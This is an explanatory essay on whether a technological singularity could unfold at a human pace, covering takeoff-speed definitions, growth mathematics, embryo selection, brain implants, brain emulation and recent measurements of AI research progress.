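# Whether a technological singularity could unfold gradually, at a human pace, and what continuity of identity would require

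## What is a gradual, human-paced singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical change in which greater-than-human intelligence drives further gains in intelligence and transforms civilisation so deeply that nobody could reliably predict the result. In the best-known versions, computers bring it about suddenly. Some writers think it could come slowly, through human enhancement. People would raise their own abilities by genetic, medical or electronic means, and each change would become ordinary before the next one arrived. Whether this could happen and whether it would be good are separate questions, but both depend on what "singularity" and "gradual" mean, and writers use each word in several ways.

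### Good, Vinge and the senses of "singularity"

The central argument for a technological singularity predates the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually cited as 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, including ones better than itself, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

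The argument relies on an improvement loop, in which each gain in intelligence speeds up the work that produces the next. Good wrote about machines, but the loop could also involve people, since geneticists who had made themselves more intelligent would be better able to find the next improvement. Despite the word "explosion", the loop has no set speed, and each cycle could take an hour or a century.

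The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, credits John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word, for a point towards which accelerating technology seemed to be heading. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essential feature is the arrival of minds greater than human. Without them, he expected only a glut of new technology that nobody would properly absorb.

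Vinge also went beyond Good's loop in claiming that our models of the future stop working at that point. He thought the change would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, with the human era over perhaps "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such mind appears. He based this on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials even faster would open a similar gap over us. The comparison gives some reason to expect faster change, but it doesn't justify an estimate of a month or two, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to offer.

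The philosopher David Chalmers sorted out the usage. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three senses:

- In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences.
- In the moderate sense, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's loop, at whatever speed.
- In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

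The strict sense rules out a gradual singularity by definition, since the steps have to become infinitely short. The loose sense is too broad, since it might include railways. The definition at the start of this section therefore combines the moderate sense, which Chalmers treats as the core meaning, with Vinge's point about prediction.

### What drives the change

Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that one could fairly call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

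He used the term intelligence amplification for the routes that start from people rather than from a separate machine. He thought these were very likely easier than pure artificial intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain, and building on that should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of a person and a computer. He noted that a direct link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. He also proposed experiments on animal embryos to see what a developing brain would do with access to simulated neural structures.

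Vinge's notion of amplification is very broad. He counted every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence, and he thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, amplification began long ago, perhaps with writing, and no threshold marks where "greater than human" starts. Chalmers saw a related problem. If we keep calling enhanced people human, then by definition no human ever exceeds human intelligence. He fixed the baseline at present human standards, which seems the sensible solution.

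Vinge's later wording shows that the definition doesn't specify what would drive a singularity. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described technology with which we can "create (or become)" creatures who surpass us in every intellectual and creative dimension. We would create them through artificial intelligence or become them through enhancement.

### How fast it goes

Writers call the passage from roughly human-level to far greater intelligence a takeoff. They describe takeoffs as slow or fast, or sometimes soft or hard, but they define these terms differently. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, contrasted a soft takeoff with a hard one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses three categories in his book *Superintelligence*, which the research group AI Impacts summarises. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided takeoffs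 in another way.

| Writer | Slow or soft | Moderate | Fast or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | years | | perhaps under 100 hours |
| Bostrom | decades or centuries | months or years | minutes to days |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | years or decades | | months, weeks or days |

A five-year transition is soft by Vinge's definition, moderate by Bostrom's and slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. The researcher Paul Christiano instead uses economic growth to define a slow takeoff. On his test, which AI Impacts also reports, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff can therefore count as slow even if growth is far above its recent rate, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year and the world economy has recently grown by around 3%.

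Steady technical progress also doesn't guarantee a steady effect on everyday life. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online essay, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. If the AI part starts small and grows faster than the rest, it barely shows in total output until shortly before it dominates. Anyone watching the growth figures would see a jump, even though engineers would have seen the change coming for years.

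Bostrom's categories and the Cotton-Barratt and Ord definition both measure speed from the point when a machine reaches about human level. Measuring it this way assumes that machines drive the change, which is one reason people so often confuse how fast a singularity happens with what drives it. The two can vary independently, and each of the four combinations of speed and driver has at least one example.

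**A fast takeoff through artificial intelligence** is the main scenario of Vinge's 1993 essay, in which researchers adjust a few parameters after a series of failed models and the next model wakes up. In his 2005 talk, he said the whole transition might take less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge supported the idea with the example of the Slammer computer worm, which he recalled had reached nearly every machine it could infect within about 20 minutes. He also said that such a fast takeoff frightened him, and that most of his friends in the field thought it terribly unlikely.

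*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay by the head of OpenAI, describes a gradual singularity driven by AI. Altman says that the takeoff has already begun and that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". Existing AI systems help researchers build better ones, which he calls a larval form of recursive self-improvement. He also expects brain-computer interfaces, perhaps by 2035, and supposes that some people will "plug in", but he treats these interfaces as a result of the change rather than a cause.

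The clearest example of people being enhanced quickly comes from fiction. In Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), which Vinge gives as his example of a hard takeoff, a biologist injects himself with cells that he has made intelligent, and they begin to improve him. The example fits imperfectly, because the cells soon have plans of their own. In the 2008 interview, Vinge imagined a less sensational version, in which one segment of society absorbs immense changes and moves away from everyone else. That would be abrupt for those left behind, however it felt to the people changing.

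**Enhanced people, gradual.** Most of Vinge's amplification projects belong here: better interfaces, better prosthetics, and better ways for groups to think together. Each is useful by itself, and most of the people pursuing them never think about a singularity. Some biological methods would necessarily be slow. If anyone extended Vinge's embryo experiments from animals to people, each new generation would need about twenty years to grow up before it could help design the next.

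Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) falls on both sides of the division. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects machines to reach human level by about 2030 and people to merge with them, so that it eventually makes little sense to ask which of the two is driving the change. Vinge lists the book's scenario among the soft takeoffs. Under a rule that Chalmers adopts for convenience, anyone whose thinking runs partly on non-biological components counts as artificial, so Kurzweil's merged people would be a form of AI. A rule based on ancestry, or on who makes the decisions, would class them as enhanced humans. The label itself matters little, but a claim that "people" or "machines" will lead the way may be true only because of the rule used to classify them.

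### Three clocks

Here, a change is human-paced if it is slow enough for people to understand, judge and adapt to each step before the next arrives. The required pace depends on who is adapting, and at least three timescales matter.

A person needs time to learn what a new capacity does, try it or watch others try it, and decide whether to adopt it. This may take a few weeks for a pill that wears off by evening, but it takes years for something like learning a profession. One year is a reasonable round figure.

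Institutions revise their rules more slowly. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, in January 2012, and companies had to comply from May 2018. That one law took a little over six years, although officials already understood the subject fairly well. Courts, schools and professional bodies add their own delays.

A generation, about 25 years, is the longest of the three. It matters because children who grow up with a technology take it for granted, which their parents seldom do, and because nobody can know the full effects of a change made before birth until the people born with it are adults.

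These three figures are rough, and readers can substitute their own. A change can be slow enough by one measure and too fast by another. For example, a new form of enhancement every ten years would give individuals plenty of time and legislators enough, but every generation would grow up in a different world from the one its parents had prepared for it.

Even if a singularity is by definition unpredictable, people might still understand it step by step, because following a course as it happens is much easier than predicting all of it from the start. Nobody in 1700 could have described the year 2000, yet people in every decade between coped more or less with the next one. Vinge recalled in the Orban interview that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar reply to him in 1982. Moravec accepted the argument but rejected the word "singularity", because participants would experience a smooth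 transition, and he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge partly conceded, saying that minds greater than ours may be beyond our understanding, but that this may be a moot point if we become smarter ourselves on the way.

### What the growth curves imply

Suppose some ability doubles every 10 years. This is exponential growth. The ability reaches four times its starting level after 20 years and about a thousand times after a century. It never becomes infinite, and the doubling time stays the same. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

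| Doubling | Level reached | Years elapsed if every doubling takes 10 years | Length of this doubling if each takes half as long as the last | Years elapsed in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 years | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 5 years | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 2.5 years | 17.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 40 | 15 months | 18.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 7.5 months | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | about a week | 19.98 |

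The shrinking intervals (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The smooth formula 20/(20 − *t*) gives the same levels after *t* years. It grows without limit as *t* approaches 20, and mathematicians call a point like that a singularity.

Chalmers quotes a well-known series of this kind from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the computers they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two years after that take six months. These periods add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines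 could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. He also notes that the laws of physics would keep the speed finite, and that Yudkowsky later withdrew the estimate.

Whether growth follows one curve or the other depends on how hard each further gain is. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, sets out his equation for this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

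Optimisation power is the amount of effort that goes into raising the system's intelligence. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so the higher it is, the smaller the gain from a given amount of effort. In Good's loop, effort grows in proportion to the intelligence already achieved. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles, growth follows the runaway series in the table. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence doubles, it cancels the growth in effort, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Since the loop is present in all three cases, disagreement about whether the singularity would be abrupt is largely disagreement about recalcitrance, on which there is very little direct evidence.

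The three senses of "singularity" differ in the growth curve they require. An ordinary exponential is enough for the loose sense, while the strict sense requires something like the halving series. The moderate sense doesn't require a particular curve, only that the loop continues until intelligence is far above the human level. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) makes the same point about hardware, where exponential growth has to continue only long enough to create our successors.

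A singularity in the moderate sense requires little speed. If each human generation used its abilities to make the next one 10% more intelligent, at 25 years a generation, intelligence would double in a little over seven generations, or about 180 years. This is Good's loop carried out by people, and it stays within all three clocks. The growth can also level off. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain yields only 5% at the next step, then 2.5%, and so on, so that intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. Diminishing returns of this sort are among the philosopher David Thorstad's objections to the idea of a singularity.

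All these numbers assume a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something, and psychologists have not agreed on one. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, on which exponential growth becomes a straight line. For people living through the change, the choice of scale matters less than it might seem, because they can measure the time between noticeable steps whatever the scale.

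Progress can be smooth and still too fast for people to keep up with. Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and says that wonders soon become routine. That description of the curve fits any exponential, however fast. Doubling every four months is as smooth as doubling every ten years, but it would multiply an ability eightfold within the year a person needs to adapt, and about 260,000-fold within the six years a law needs to take effect. Altman himself raises the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. If legislators took six years to bring a rule into force, research would meanwhile advance by the equivalent of 60 years at the old pace in the first case, and 720 in the second.

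In the halving series, the first doubling takes 10 years, which is already too quick for the generational clock. The second takes 5 years, which is too quick for institutions, and the fifth takes seven and a half months, which is too quick for the individual. The curve stays smooth throughout, and all five doublings take less than 20 years in total.

Even slow exponential growth, with ability doubling every 10 years, can become too fast for people to keep up with, depending on what counts as a step. If each doubling feels like one step, people and parliaments always have 10 years to adjust, which is enough. But if they have to adjust to each addition as large as the original ability, they have less time for each step. The first addition takes 10 years and the second just under six. After about 38 years, when ability is 14 times its starting level, each addition takes less than a year.

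The clocks may also speed up. People who had enhanced their own minds would presumably learn and decide faster, so the process that speeds up the change would also speed up their adjustment to it. This is the main reason to think the driver affects the pace at all. In his 2005 talk, Vinge hoped that amplification would let researchers keep up as the runaway approached, though he allowed that it might not slow the transition itself. However, only enhanced people would benefit directly. Institutions would benefit less, because they also have to bring unenhanced people along, and the generational clock would change least, unless someone also found a way to shorten childhood.

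## How fast could human enhancement raise intelligence?

How fast enhanced people could drive an improvement loop depends on how much intelligence each cycle adds and how long it lasts. A cycle includes the research behind a new method, the trials, regulatory approval, and the time before the enhanced people do research of their own. That last delay varies most, since a scientist who takes a useful pill can return to research the same day, whereas an enhanced embryo needs about twenty years to grow up and begin.

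Any enhancement method also has to compete with ordinary social change, which has already raised scores on intelligence tests without genetic selection or implants. IQ tests use a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, puts the rise at about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though it may be ending. At that rate, scores rise about 7.5 points over a 25-year generation. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect and disagree about how much of it reflects better thinking rather than more practice at abstract puzzles.

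### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and then transfer an embryo to the womb. In embryo selection, a laboratory reads DNA from a few cells of each embryo before the transfer and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence, without altering its DNA.

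Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. Their calculation multiplies two numbers:

expected gain = expected best of *n* draws × spread among sibling embryos

The first number comes from statistics alone. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 averages 1.54 above the mean. The highest of a hundred averages 2.51 above it. For the spread among siblings, Shulman and Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, gives a range of 7 to 11 and calls their choice conservative. For the best of ten embryos, 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5 points, which matches the average gain in the paper's simulation of ten million couples. For the best of a hundred, 2.51 × 7.5 is about 18.8 points.

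Both figures assume a score that reads each embryo's genetic prospects perfectly. To see what an imperfect score does, it helps to take the 7.5 apart. The variance of IQ, which is the square of its standard deviation, is 225. Suppose that variants a score could read account for half of this, and that half of the genetic part lies between siblings rather than between families. That leaves 56.25, and the square root of 56.25 is 7.5. Now replace the first "half" with *v*, the share of IQ variance that a real score captures within families:

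expected gain = expected best of *n* draws × 15 × √(*v*/2)

| Share of variance captured (*v*) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5 points | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain. Selecting from 100 embryos instead of 10 raises the gain by only about 60%. *How to Make Superbabies*, an online essay in favour of more powerful methods, shows the gain nearly levelling off after about 40 embryos, with only one more IQ point from going from 100 to 200. A typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos.

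### What real predictors achieve

Karavani and colleagues published an early estimate for real scores in *Cell* in 2019. They put the average gain at about 2.5 points with five embryos and about 3 with ten, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). By the formula above, those gains correspond to a score that captures about 4% of the variance.

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, now claims much more. In September 2026 its founder advertised a model worth 14 IQ points. That is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten, so only parents who would otherwise have picked the lowest-scoring one would gain that much. Compared with an average embryo, the company's whitepaper gives a gain of about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. These numbers fit the formula if the score captures 19% of the variance, the share the company reports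 between siblings.

Several things could make the real gain smaller. The company calculated the 19% after adjusting for the unreliability of its test of verbal and numerical reasoning, which came from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. It checked the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, and polygenic scores usually predict less well in other populations. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, estimates that prediction within families can reach at most about 14%, which gives roughly 6 points from ten embryos. The company's adjustment could explain part of the disagreement, depending on how unreliable the test is.

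Older estimates of the ceiling were higher. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016–17, put it at 33% or more, which would mean a gain of about 9 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. But the 33% came from comparisons of unrelated people, which can pick up advantages that families pass on through the home. Embryo selection can't make use of those advantages, because siblings share a home.

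The same analysis also modelled how embryos are lost in practice. The best one may not survive freezing, the next may fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry. Choosing among ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would in theory gain about 3 points, but the modelled gains for two real groups of patients were 0.39 and 0.68 points. These gains rise in proportion to the theoretical one, so Nucleus's claimed score would increase them to roughly 1 and 1.6 points. Young couples who chose IVF purely for selection would probably do better, since they'd have more embryos to choose from.

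Professional bodies remain unconvinced. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The objection doesn't show that the average gain is zero, because choosing among ten embryos by score can raise intelligence on average and still miss the smartest one most of the time. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further in December 2025, concluding that such screening "should not be used clinically at this time". *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review, also finds that clinics don't offer it as standard care. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that geneticists themselves disagree. Patients can still buy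 it, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes one who paid about $10,000.

If the company's figure is right, a generation of embryo selection raises a selected child's IQ by about as much as the Flynn effect raised everybody's. A small shift in an average has a larger effect at the extremes, where many researchers come from. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 740 scores above 145. If the average rises by 7 points, the proportion becomes about 1 in 177. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, IVF is unlikely ever to account for more than about 10% of the American population. If a tenth of children were selected, the number of people above 145 would rise by about a third, which would be useful to science but wouldn't amount to an intelligence explosion. Shulman and Bostrom similarly predicted a significant but probably not drastic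 effect over 50 years, and larger effects over several generations.

The first child from this kind of screening was born in mid-2020. She or he could start doing research in the early 2040s.

### Several generations in a laboratory

Breeding for a trait normally takes a human generation per round, because the selected embryos have to grow up and have children. Iterated embryo selection would avoid that wait. Carl Shulman first described the current version in 2009, according to *iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Sparrow (2013), in *In vitro eugenics*, discussed much the same procedure. It has four steps:

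1. Score a set of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, in six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then implant an embryo.

Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with 250 years for ten ordinary generations. If each round added 7 points, the total would be 70, but this isn't a forecast. Each round uses up some of the variation among the original donors, and nobody knows whether the effects of so many variants would keep adding up far outside the observed human range. An IQ of 170 also means little, because there are too few people at that level to calibrate a test.

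The main obstacle is the second step, because scientists can't yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guessed that the whole method was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. No couple could afford that on their own, so the children might be unrelated to the parents who raised them. Scientists would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

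Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle produce large gains too. *Embryo Editing*, a companion to the same analysis, points out that if one edited embryo fails to implant, another would have about the same gain. However, each edit adds very little, and editors must identify the variants that actually affect intelligence, while a genetic score can predict it from variants that are only near the causal ones.

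Neither method speeds up the enhancement loop much. Iterated selection produces a larger gain per cycle by fitting many rounds of breeding into each one, but the resulting child still has to grow up before doing research.

### Why childhood limits the loop

Suppose each cycle of enhancement takes 25 years and adds 7 IQ points, the gain Nucleus claims for selecting among ten embryos. A child would need 20 of those years to grow up and train, and research, trials and approval of the next method would take the other 5. Four cycles would take a century and add 28 points.

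Now suppose that each cohort finishes the research part in half the time its predecessors needed, which is a very generous assumption for a gain of 7 points.

| Cycle | Growing up | Research, trials and approval | Total years elapsed | Years elapsed if research never speeds up | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 5 years | 25 | 25 | 7 points |
| 2 | 20 years | 2.5 years | 47.5 | 50 | 14 |
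| 3 | 20 years | 15 months | 68.8 | 75 | 21 |
| 4 | 20 years | 7.5 months | 89.4 | 100 | 28 |
| 10 | 20 years | about 4 days | 210 | 250 | 70 |

Because research time halves with each cycle, it totals less than ten years however many cycles there are, but each generation still takes 20 years to grow up. Intelligence therefore rises by 0.28 points a year at first and never by more than 0.35, compared with 0.3 for the Flynn effect. If growing up took no time, infinitely many cycles would fit into a decade, which would be a singularity in Chalmers's strict sense.

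A longer research stage leaves more room for acceleration. If research and trials took 20 years at the start, the cycle would last 40, and speeding them up could at most double the pace. Some of the time spent growing up is schooling, which very intelligent children might finish early. If they began research at 16, the limit would be 0.44 points a year. They would still need time to mature biologically, however intelligent they were.

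The example assumes that each cycle gives the same gain, an assumption that matters more than the exact number of years. If every cohort found a method twice as powerful as the last, the gains would be 7, 14, 28 and 56 points, a total of 105 after 89 years. Childhood limits how often gains can come, but not how large each one is. Successful iterated selection could produce one generation several standard deviations above its parents. Parliaments would have two decades to prepare while those children grew up, which is plenty of time for institutions to act, but the change might still be too large for one generation to absorb.

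Unenhanced scientists would also keep improving the methods while the first enhanced children grew up, so a child born in year 12 would get a better method than one born in year 5. Progress could therefore be faster than the table suggests, but for the first twenty years or more, enhanced people wouldn't be contributing to those improvements.

### Drugs and gene editing for adults

Enhancing people who are already adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. A new drug typically needs a decade or more of research and trials, but a working scientist can benefit as soon as it is available.

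Drugs would probably raise intelligence only slightly. *SRG 4* mentions a suggestion that creatine, a dietary supplement, might add 3 IQ points in ordinary people, but this was one commentator's guess rather than a trial result. Stimulants can help a tired person concentrate, which is different from making a rested person much more intelligent. Drug effects also don't accumulate the way gains from genetic selection do. Doubling the dose rarely doubles the benefit, so each further gain would need another drug that works differently.

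Gene editing in adults is much further off. It would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons and change many variants in each, because each variant has such a small effect. Editing variants that act while the brain is forming would probably do nothing in adults. Nobody has shown that this kind of treatment can raise intelligence in people.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine, or sends signals from a machine to the brain. Adults can use one, and engineers can improve its software within weeks. If such devices made people better researchers, who then improved the devices, this cycle could be far faster than enhancement that starts with an embryo.

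Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, operated on its first patient in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own announcements, reports 21 participants at the end of January 2026, with trials open in four countries. By November the company claimed more than 30. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the company also announced US Food and Drug Administration approval for its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support an application to sell a device. The announcement didn't give the trial's size or length. The implant remains experimental, and the trials are for people with paralysis or severe speech loss.

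Some participants with Neuralink's brain implant have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company has used recordings of participants' brain signals to train models that read them more reliably. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for moving a cursor. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) The Russian report *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026) describes the record and includes a claim that it beats most able-bodied people. For some participants, daily ten-minute calibration has become weekly.

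Neuralink has also tested new functions with a man who can't speak. He used the implant to phone his wife in a synthetic voice and to give instructions to Grok, an AI system. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), these functions were prototypes, and the company had published no detailed figures for their speed or accuracy.

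This is an enormous gain for someone who can't move, but for a healthy person it would roughly replace a mouse, since Neuralink puts able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second.

### The limit of 10 bits per second

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister think the similarity between those figures is not a coincidence. Their paper *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), summarised in Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), surveys the information rates of typing, movement, perception and memory. Although the tasks have little in common, people performed them all at around 10 bits per second.

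The measure counts only choices that affect the outcome. How hard a typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. A typist who produces 120 words a minute types about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

This suggests that an implant could remove the effort of typing but would soon be limited by how fast the user can decide what to type. Zheng and Meister say, half in jest, that a very advanced Neuralink might carry language about as fast as a telephone call. Even Vinge's link of 100 bits per second would be ten times their estimate of 10. The cursor record of 11.32 bits per second doesn't refute them, because their figure is an order of magnitude rather than an exact ceiling.

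Jiang accepts much of the argument but notes that the measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. The size of that stream is an empirical question. Jiang doubts that it is faster by several orders of magnitude, partly because brain rhythms have stayed similar across mammals while brain size has grown several thousandfold. This suggests that the timing of thought is tied to the speed of muscles.

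More electrodes would also pick up words that a person is reading, suppressing or only considering. The person would have to select and confirm words before they counted as speech, and that takes attention. Prediction can reduce the number of choices, as autocomplete does, so Jiang expects real gains at first and then strongly diminishing ones. Sending skills into the brain looks no easier. A pianist's technique depends on the hands that learned it, so another person would still have to practise, though stimulation might speed up the learning.

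Very high intelligence is possible even with a low output rate. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes about 5 bits for a beginner or the world champion, but the champion chooses better moves. An implant that improved memory or judgement could therefore be valuable even at 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's argument counts against the hope that a faster connection would be enough, which underlies Neuralink's talk of greater bandwidth between people and machines.

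A short command to Grok can also start a lot of work. But most of the extra intelligence is then in the machine, and a healthy person could give the same command by voice.

### Emulation as a limiting case

Whole brain emulation would remove both the need for a childhood and the 10-bit limit. It means recording the structure of a particular brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, and nobody has come close to doing this for a human. If it worked, the emulation would begin with an adult's memories and skills. Whether it would be the same person is a separate question, which also arises when neurons are replaced gradually. An emulated scientist running at normal speed would think much as the original did, perhaps with better access to data, and this looks like ordinary enhancement.

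But the speed depends on the hardware. Twenty years of learning would take two years on a computer that runs the emulation at ten times normal speed, and about a week at a thousand times normal speed. The operators could also copy a trained researcher instead of training another, and the copies could start work immediately. No part of the cycle would then have to last as long as a childhood. Chalmers's speed explosion would become possible, with emulated researchers designing faster computers to run on. Physical experiments and chip factories would still impose some delay.

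Brain emulations might not feel rushed. At a thousand times normal speed, one could spend a subjective year getting used to a new ability while less than nine hours passed outside. But everyone else would face 6,000 years of emulated research in the six years that a new law can take. A speed limit on the hardware could keep emulation at a human pace, but only if every operator obeyed it, including those with the most to gain from going faster.

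## Would artificial intelligence overtake human enhancement?

Enhancement might be slow enough for everyone to follow and still not bring about a gradual singularity, because AI could get there first. The argument that it would has three premises:

1. AI improves on a much shorter cycle than people do.
2. Whoever uses the faster route gains an advantage over those who don't.
3. Nobody can hold everyone to the slower route.

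If all three are true, enhancement won't set the pace, however well it works. The argument also assumes that AI will eventually do research better than enhanced people can, since short cycles matter little if the gains stop below that level. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Embryo selection might add about 7 IQ points a generation, so an AI that levelled off only somewhat above today's best researchers could stay ahead of enhanced people for a long time.

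### How quickly AI improves

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It reports a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a human expert would take to do a task. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length.

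METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, using 228 tasks, and found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest that METR's tasks can measure.

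These figures are less exact than they look. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar. The tests also differ from real work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every task, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes.

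Some companies now publish results from their own daily work, and these are much lower than estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He finds that this task length also grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October 2026 than the benchmark estimates implied.

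This is strong evidence against reading the benchmark trend as a forecast of real work. It is weaker evidence that human enhancement could keep up with AI. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if horizons in real work doubled only once every two years, AI would close the gap in ten years, half the time an enhanced embryo needs to grow up.

The improvement loop depends more directly on whether AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In the same month, the company's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards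 Potential RSI in 2027* gives the company's estimate as at least 1.5 times the earlier rate.

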